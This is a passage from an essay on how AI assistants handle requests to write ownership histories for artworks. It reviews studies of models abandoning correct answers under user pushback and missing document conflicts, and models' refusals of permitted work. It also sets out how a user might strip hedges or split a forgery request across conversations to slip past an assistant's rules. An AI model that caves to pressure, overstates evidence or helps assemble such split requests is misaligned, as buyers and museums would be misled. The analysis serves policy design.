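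A short profile of the user, placed just before the message, raised the rate by about seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the average rate was 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open. An owner who opens with "nobody in my family would have lied about this" may therefore get a less honest answer than one who asks what could be wrong with the papers. The users in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study were invented, so its figures are not rates for ordinary conversations.

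A model that starts with a careful answer may still abandon it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different stages of training. Versions saved before the models were trained to be assistants largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with that later training did. If the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

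When measurements in two documents disagree, the owner may object, "No, the seller just left out the base." Unless the owner supplies a new measurement, the assistant should repeat that the question is open, because agreeing would tell the owner nothing about the base. If the owner does supply one, the assistant should change its answer.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning at length before answering reduces models' sycophancy overall but can also hide it, because models sometimes construct "superficially coherent but logically flawed justifications" for a biased conclusion. The invented custom about measuring bronzes would be such a justification.

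Users may not notice the problem either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Checking before drafting

A model may also overlook a conflict when the user has no preference. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested this with short tax cases. In one case, a married couple files separately, and the researchers added a sentence stating that they file jointly. The models could return a tax bill, or leave the answer blank if the facts did not determine the bill.

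The four models that were best at ordinary cases gave the same answer as before the change in 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, without flagging a problem. But when Sadowski and Chudziak asked the same models only to check whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. They did much better on missing facts, almost never returning the original answer when the researchers removed a necessary figure.

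This test was artificial because the models could return only a number, not a comment. An assistant writing a paragraph about a bronze might mention the conflict without being asked. Conflicts in family papers are probably harder to spot, though, because both documents can be true, as the grandmother's note and the 1974 invoice can. The models caught nearly all the cases of filing both jointly and separately, but only 30% to 59% of those where a taxpayer had a child and "no dependents", which can both be true because a child does not always count as a dependent.

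Asking a model to be balanced may not be enough. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had three models write short reports from web passages that contradicted one another. About half the claims in the reports were supported by at least one passage and contradicted by another. Detailed instructions to hedge, name sources and note disagreements hardly changed that proportion.

The researchers call these results "suggestive rather than conclusive". Their method may also penalise good writing. If a report says that one source gives 22 cm and another gives 24 cm, the method can count this as two one-sided claims, even though the report tells the reader about the conflict.

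Liu and colleagues had more success when they told models which claims were in conflict and asked them to answer again. In a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, this corrected 37% to 74% of the wrong answers where the method had detected a conflict, depending on the model, and changed fewer than 4% of the right ones to wrong ones.

Both experiments suggest that an assistant should look for conflicts as a separate task before drafting. For the bronze, it could compare every date, height, place and name in the table of sources, list the disagreements, and refer to that list while it writes.

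A written list may also help the assistant resist pressure. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked a model to interpret statistical results under neutral and one-sided instructions. The one-sided instructions often changed the tone of its reports, but changed its conclusions in only a few combinations of instruction and data. When the results themselves showed that something else explained an apparent effect, all 120 reports gave the right conclusion. Statistical results are very different from family papers, but an explicit note that the heights disagree might help in a similar way.

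### What a lawyer may do with a witness

Lawyers face a similar problem when a client's memory does not fit the documents. The American Bar Association's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (Formal Opinion 508, 2023) explains the limits on preparing witnesses under the association's model rules.

It opens with a scene from the television series *Deadwood*. Jack McCall has shot Wild Bill Hickok in front of witnesses. His lawyer asks whether Hickok ever killed a relative of his, "possibly a brother in Abilene". McCall repeats the phrase thoughtfully. He now has a motive he had not mentioned before, although the lawyer has not told him to lie.

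According to the opinion, a lawyer may ask what a witness remembers, use documents to refresh the witness's memory, and test the account against other expected testimony. A lawyer may also suggest wording that makes the witness's meaning clear, and explain that "I do not recall" can be a truthful answer. But a lawyer must not advise or help a witness to testify falsely. The opinion's examples of misconduct include encouraging a client to misstate where a fall happened so that the client has a valid claim.

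Much of this suits an assistant. It can show the owner that the note and the invoice disagree, ask what the family remembers, help word the answer clearly, and say that "we don't know" is acceptable. But suggesting an explanation, such as "Perhaps your grandmother was talking about an earlier collector?", is uncomfortably close to the brother in Abilene.

The assistant should ask an open question, such as what the grandmother used to say about the bronze, before showing the owner the list of explanations. Seeing the explanations first may change what the owner remembers, though it won't change a measurement taken with a ruler.

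The opinion also mentions a court that penalised a law firm for letting a client submit a false affidavit. The client insisted that it was true, but the court held that "no reasonable lawyer would believe it" given the other evidence. An assistant could adopt a similar standard and decline to write a story that the documents it has plainly contradict, however often the user repeats it.

The comparison fails in other ways. A lawyer owes the court a duty of candour and can lose the right to practise for breaking it, but an assistant answers to no court. The lawyer also knows the client, can inspect the original papers and can talk to the relatives, while an assistant often has only a stranger's typed summary. A witness may be cross-examined by someone looking for weak points, but the curator who reads the owner's letter may hope to acquire the bronze and so have less reason to look for them.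 Because there are fewer checks on its suggestions, an assistant should be more careful than the opinion requires a lawyer to be.

Models don't yet seem very good at the questioning. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 models act as lawyers, interview simulated clients and write a legal memo. The 461 cases came from real court opinions, so the researchers could compare each client's story with the court's findings. No model scored above 0.58 out of 1 for asking the follow-up questions that legal experts wanted. Models sometimes accepted a client's unverified account and built a legal argument on it. They did worst with clients who deferred to them or said little, and an owner who knows nothing about provenance is likely to behave the same way. However, other AI models did the scoring, and real clients may behave differently from simulated ones.

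### Making the papers match

An owner convinced that the seller left the base out of the measurement may ask the assistant to change "22 cm" to "24 cm" on a scan of the invoice. That is forgery, even if 24 cm is the right height, because the altered invoice would misrepresent what the seller wrote in 1974. Adding a year or the word "bronze" to the grandmother's note would also be forgery. The assistant should refuse and should not help with a less obvious alteration instead.

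An honest person may make such a request, thinking of it as fixing a typing error. The assistant can explain that the wrong-looking number is evidence. If the family once had two bronzes, "22 cm" may be the only remaining trace of the other bronze, and changing it would permanently attach that bronze's invoice to this one.

The assistant should still correct transcription errors in its own table and note the change, for example if the owner typed "22" and the invoice reads "24". If the seller's firm still exists, the owner can ask it to check its records and write a letter dated the day it is written.

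The owner might instead propose leaving out the invoice. That wouldn't be forgery, but the museum would see a note about a pre-war purchase without the invoice that casts doubt on it. The assistant should advise sending both documents, with a cover letter that describes how the owner measured the figure.

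## Where else the line could be drawn

The proposed rule (the task rule) sorts requests by the kind of task. It doesn't apply to an owner who quietly leaves the 1974 invoice out of the envelope, because the owner hasn't asked anyone to draft, suggest or reconcile anything. Yet it counts the careful provenance text for the bronze as risky help, even though that text adds nothing to the papers. An assistant could instead go by the user's apparent purpose (the purpose rule), by whether its answer claims more than the evidence shows (the evidence rule), or by who will rely on the text (the reader rule).

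### The case for going by task

A developer can write the task rule in six lines, and an owner can learn them before asking for anything. Two readers of the same request would usually agree on which line it falls under, though they would agree far less often on whether the user sounded honest. That agreement about the lines also lets a developer test whether an assistant follows the rule.

The task rule also suits an assistant that cannot verify ownership documents, because the assistant decides from the request alone. A user can't change its decision with a moving family story. The assistant can also decline to suggest previous owners without implying that the current owner is a thief, because everyone gets the same reply.

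The task requested is a poor guide to what the answer contains. The careless timeline counted as organising facts, yet it would have got the bronze past the 1970 threshold. One could patch the rule by splitting its categories, so that an assistant may transcribe an auction lot entry but not match it to an object, or may draft from sources but not write across a gap in the ownership record. Each of these patches depends on whether the assistant has added something that no source supports, so after three or four of them the task rule becomes the evidence rule with more categories.

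### Going by purpose

In 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s evolving Model Spec aims to guide the behavior of AI models* (2024) reports an example in which the model should refuse a would-be shoplifter but help a shopkeeper, though both may want to know the same shoplifting methods. Under a similar rule for provenance, a model would help an heir but refuse someone who wants a cover story for a smuggled statue.

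This works well when the user states a bad purpose. Suppose a user writes that a statue was dug up last spring and needs a Swiss collector in its ownership history. The assistant should stop helping altogether, even with archives and auction records that it would discuss with anyone else. Under the task rule alone, it would keep reading old catalogues for this user.

Few people who want a false history will admit it, though, and some, like Crowley, sincerely believe in their objects. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the 2024 draft, also lists "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" among the default behaviours. With that default, the purpose rule mostly catches people who say they are being dishonest.

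Without it, the assistant has to guess from tone. An owner who asks "The museum needs evidence from before 1970, so who had it then?" is more open about what the answer is for than one who says "I'm curious who might have had it in the fifties", but the first question sounds worse. If the assistant refuses the first and answers the second, owners will learn not to mention the museum.

### Going by evidence

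Under the evidence rule, an assistant would check its own draft before sending it:

1. It splits the draft into separate claims, including the ones that a semicolon or a word like "remained" makes.
2. It puts the exact words of the supporting source beside each claim.
3. It compares the two. The source has to be about this object, and has to be as definite as the draft.
4. It weakens any claim that goes further than its source, or removes the claim and leaves a gap.

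Eight phrases in the smooth text about the bronze would fail. The careful text would pass, and so would a list of possible holders, as long as it presents them only as people worth checking.

This rule is attractive because one test covers all six kinds of help, and the assistant can mostly apply it using what is in the conversation. But the documents in the conversation may be forged. Crowley's invoices would have supported, word for word, a claim of purchase from Hewett in 1976. The best an assistant can do is write "according to an invoice dated 1976" and add that nobody has examined the original.

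The evidence rule is also harder for an assistant to follow than the task rule. Models drop hedges when they rewrite and overlook conflicts between documents, so an assistant may honestly report that its draft matches the sources when it doesn't. The rule makes no sense for fiction, because a novel goes beyond the evidence throughout.

### Going by reader

Under the reader rule, the standard is higher when the reader might take more serious action based on the text. "Try Hewett?" is a useful entry in an owner's notebook. Naming Hewett in a sale catalogue would be misleading unless some evidence connected him with the bronze. The EU import declaration does not allow for "probably", so an importer could not honestly sign one that relied on this guess.

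Researchers already work roughly like this, keeping messy notes but publishing carefully. But texts about objects get passed on, as the history of the Gilgamesh tablet was. A user can tell an assistant at most who the first reader will be, and the assistant can't verify even that.

If users get freer answers by asking for "private notes", some will soon learn to use the phrase. An honest owner may also copy the notes into a letter a year later, having forgotten how loose they were. It therefore seems safer to let the rule about intended readers add requirements but never remove them. Work meant for a customs officer should get extra checking, and a user who wants something "just for me" should still get a label on every guess.

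### What the developers' rules support

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and "illicit activities, goods, or services", but do not mention provenance, antiquities or forged documents. The bans are broad enough to cover Crowley's invoices and the coffin's export licence, and arguably an invented collector in a letter to a museum. They give no guidance on an honest owner who wants a gap in the ownership history filled. The wording on fraud is probably not new, because OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) does not include it among the November changes.

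An assistant that can act on a user's behalf could do more harm, since it could send the letter itself. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits using the company's agent to mislead others, including for financial gain. Like the general ban on fraud, this prohibition depends on what the user is doing to somebody else, so it supports the purpose and reader rules more than the task rule.

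The usage policies also contain something close to a reader rule. They forbid users to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, including submissions that affect a person's interests in insurance or legal matters. An agent that filled in an insurance claim for the bronze and submitted it without anyone reading it would probably break this rule. The submission would comply if the owner read the claim first, although the owner may be the person most ready to believe an invented history.

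OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, and honesty and transparency. On the last of these, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and do not know, which is close to the evidence rule.

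Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new version that fits the dealer's problem well. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers are exempt. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

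A dealer whose bronze would qualify if it had an owner before 1970 is in a similar position, because one invented fact would satisfy the condition. Unlike the traveller, who knows whether anybody has died, the dealer may not know who owned the bronze then, so an assistant can offer to help find out.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports another example, in which the model compares job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. It may do this if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. An assistant could similarly assume that the grandmother meant the Second World War, provided it tells the owner. This is fine for a working table, but a museum that receives the finished text cannot correct the assumption.

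Earlier versions also tended to support the evidence rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treated expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's errors. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Who had my bronze in London in the 1950s?" contains an unsupported premise, since nothing establishes that the bronze was in London then. OpenAI's 2025 paper on safe completions also tends to support the rule, because it has models judge the safety of the output more than the request.

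The task rule has a precedent too. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including one under which models should comply with requests to transform sensitive content. Drawing the line by task makes sense there. By analogy, an assistant could translate a dubious provenance text from German for an heir who needs to know what is in it, as long as the translation is no more definite than the original.

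Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by two of its staff, Askell and Carlsmith. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and says the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. If that is right, a list of six permitted and forbidden tasks would fit more easily into OpenAI's document than into Anthropic's.

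Published rules are also only targets. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, CNA reports. When OpenAI evaluated its models against an earlier version of the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance. Those scores cover many kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how often a model would invent an owner.

### Five requests

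The differences between the four rules show up when they meet the same requests:

- A museum cataloguer knows that a painting was in Vienna in 1936 and in Zurich in 1947, and wants a provenance text for the museum's website.
- An heir is looking for a landscape that her great-grandparents lost in Vienna in 1938, and asks who might have had it next.
- A dealer has a bronze with a 1974 invoice, and asks for an owner before 1970.
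- A novelist wants the false history that a crooked dealer in her book shows to a buyer.
- A teacher wants a provenance text with five mistakes for students to find.

The table uses the strictest reading of the task rule, on which the assistant refuses anything risky.

| Request | Task rule | Purpose rule | Evidence rule | Reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataloguer | Refuse: it means drafting a chain | Help | Help, and leave the gap in | Help, with a source for every link, because the public will rely on the text |
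| Heir | Refuse: it means suggesting holders | Help, perhaps too freely | Help, with a reason beside each name | Help with her notes, and take more care over a legal claim |
| Dealer | Refuse: it means suggesting holders | Refuse if the request sounds dishonest | Give no owner without evidence, but help with the search | Give no owner without evidence, because a buyer will rely on the name |
| Novelist | Refuse: it means drafting a chain | Help | Unclear: there is no evidence to compare | Help: nobody buys a statue because of a novel |
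| Teacher | Refuse: it means drafting a chain | Help | Unclear, for the same reason | Help, with a notice that the text is invented |

Under the task rule, the assistant refuses all five requests, since each is for a chain of owners or a name to put in one. This stops the dealer but also denies help to the other four. If "risky" is read more mildly, to mean only "take care", the assistant can avoid the refusals but has no guidance on what care to take.

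In the heir's case, the purpose rule is too lenient. An assistant might well give her a name that it would withhold from a dealer, because her cause is good. But a good cause doesn't make a guess any safer, as the Klimt mix-up showed, and she needs guesses to be labeled the same way they would be for anyone else.

Honest sellers also look for early owners because of the 1970 threshold, so the dealer may be honest. Under the purpose rule, the assistant has to decide what "I need an owner" means. Under the evidence rule, it can tell any dealer, honest or not, to identify the seller on the invoice and look for that seller's stock book. This gives an honest dealer a useful lead, and the stock book might disprove a dishonest dealer's story.

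An assistant might also disapprove of the antiquities trade altogether. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company does not want models to decide which instructions to follow based on their own view of the social good. A dealer with a lawfully exported bronze should not get worse help because a model would prefer bronzes to stay in museums.

The evidence rule needs an exception for novelists. The simplest is to apply the rule only to claims about real objects, because nobody can launder an invented statue. But a user could exploit this exception by calling a real bronze fictional. One warning sign is detail that the story doesn't need. A scene in a novel may need a convincing list of past owners, but it rarely needs the statue's exact height or an invoice laid out for printing.

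The assistant can write the scene with an invented dealer and statue. A crook could still swap in a real bronze's measurements, but would gain only one plausible paragraph. The fraudsters described earlier wrote plenty of those without help, so it seems disproportionate to refuse every novelist in order to keep that paragraph from a crook. Satirists also want this kind of help. In 2025 the website Open Art Data posted a satirical manual that ChatGPT had written.

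If somebody posts the teacher's exercise online without the answers, a search tool may later retrieve it as a real ownership history. The assistant should therefore put "invented for teaching" in the first line of the text, where it is harder to lose than in a page header, and set the exercise in a fictional museum.

### What refusing costs

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to draft an ownership history, and 20 of them are dishonest. If the assistant refuses them all, perhaps 5 of the 20 give up and the other 15 write the false history themselves. Of the 980 honest people, suppose half go on to write their own text. Suppose too that 15% of these unaided texts contain an unsupported link, against 5% if a careful assistant had helped. The refusals would then cause

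490 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 49

extra histories with an unsupported link, and prevent 5 deliberate ones.

Refusing would still be right if each deliberate false history did about ten times as much harm as an accidental one. That is possible, because a deliberate one often hides a theft, while an accidental one may concern a bronze with nothing wrong in its past. The inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. For example, if refusal stopped all 20 dishonest users, a deliberate false history would need to be only about two and a half times as harmful.

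The assistant could instead decline only the unsupported link and draft the rest. The honest owners would still get a careful text, which removes most of the 49 from the calculation. The dishonest ones would have to invent the missing owner themselves, as they would after a full refusal.

Refusals also affect some people more than others. A large museum employs people who can write a provenance text, and a dealer can hire a researcher. An heir with a box of letters in a language she can't read may have nobody else to ask. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to some of its usage policies, which might suit a museum but would hardly help her. She could try a different assistant, but the one that agrees to help may also be the most willing to guess.

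### Deleting the hedges

Any user can cut the careful parts out of a text in a few seconds, and the assistant never sees the result. This is a serious objection to any rule that relies on wording, but some texts survive such cuts much better than others.

Consider this version of the bronze's history:

> Possibly London sale, 1968, lot 112. The present owner's grandfather, 1974.

Without the first word, the bronze meets the 1970 threshold. The careful text drafted earlier instead begins the chain in 1974, and if somebody removes every hedge from its opening sentences, the result is something like this:

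> The present owner's grandfather bought the figure in 1974. The present owner's family had it by 2003.

This overstates what the invoice and the insurance list show, but the bronze still fails the test. To make it pass, the user has to add an unsupported sentence about 1968. Someone might carelessly delete a word while shortening a paragraph, but they are much less likely to write a false sentence by accident.

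The careful text mentions the 1968 sale in its last sentences, and a user could cut the warnings there too. But the catalogue's own words would remain, and a curator could see how little they prove. An assistant should therefore quote a weak source exactly and keep it out of the chain of ownership, instead of adding it with a "possibly".

Other safeguards vary in how well they hold up:

| Safeguard | If an honest user shortens the text | If a dishonest user edits it |
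|---|---|---|
| "Possibly" or "probably" | It may go, because it looks like padding | The user deletes one word |
| Source column | It usually goes when the table becomes a paragraph | The user deletes it or invents an entry, but a reader can ask to see the papers |
| Sentence about a gap | It may go, but the dates on either side still show the missing years | The user has to remove or change the dates as well |

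How well a source column works depends on readers' habits. If museums and buyers expected a source for every owner, a text without sources would look unfinished to them, but many have accepted much less.

The assistant can make honest users less tempted to cut the caveats by writing a short version that includes them. "Probably bought by the present owner's grandfather in 1974; earlier history unknown" would fit on a museum label. No wording can stop a determined liar, but a user who kept the conversation would have a record of being told that a link had no support, and would find it awkward to claim an honest mistake if that record came out.

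### Dividing the task

A user can also spread a request over several conversations, so that no assistant sees the whole:

1. The user asks which London dealers sold South Asian bronzes in the 1950s.
2. In a new conversation, the user asks for a transcription of the 1968 catalogue page.
3. In another, the user asks the assistant to put some facts in order. They are a purchase by one of those dealers in 1951, the London sale in 1968 and the grandfather's purchase in 1974.
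4. Finally, the user pastes in a paragraph made from the result and asks for better English.

The task rule is especially weak here. Its low-risk categories cover the first three requests, and its list doesn't include correcting English. The user gets the dealer's name in the first conversation as general knowledge, then supplies it in the third as a fact they already have. The purpose rule is not much better, because no single message reveals a purpose. The user can get around the reader rule just by describing the first three requests as private notes.

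The evidence rule gives the assistant one good opportunity, in the third conversation. If its table has a source column, the entry for 1951 is blank, and the assistant can ask which document records the purchase. An honest owner who had forgotten where the name came from might stop and check. If a dishonest owner just types "invoice", the assistant can ask for a photograph, which the user would then have to find or forge.

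Labelling a suggested name helps if the label stays with the name. Suppose the first assistant lists the dealers in a table headed "sold similar objects; no known connection with this bronze". The next assistant can see that the name was a suggestion if the owner pastes that table into the third conversation, but not if the owner retypes the name alone. A visible gap has the same limitation, because an assistant that receives only the filled version cannot tell that there was a gap.

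Memory might help catch some of this. The new Model Spec encourages models to use what they learned in earlier conversations, and Clubic gives the example of a model that recalls the names of a user's three restaurants when it writes a marketing plan. An assistant with such a memory could notice that it had itself suggested the 1951 dealer. But a user can switch to another company's product. Storing suspicions about people also intrudes on their privacy, and an heir who once phrased a question badly should not have it held against her.

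The revised Spec also prohibits models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, as thezvi notes. This would apply to an agent that passed a forbidden draft to a second agent, but it doesn't stop a user from doing the same thing by hand.

A developer can look for patterns across a whole account. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts linked to online fraud networks, which had used its models for translation as well as for scam scripts and impersonation. Translation is harmless in itself, but it counted against these accounts because of their other activity. A fraud network leaves far more evidence than a dealer with one statue, who might ask only four ordinary questions about it among hundreds of others.

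If the task is divided among several assistants, none of them sees the whole history, but somebody eventually has to read the assembled version. The museum can ask for documents supporting every transfer, as Sotheby's did in effect when it questioned Crowley's invoices. No such document exists for the 1951 purchase, and if the dealer's stock book survives, the museum can write to the archive that holds it and may learn that the firm never had the bronze.
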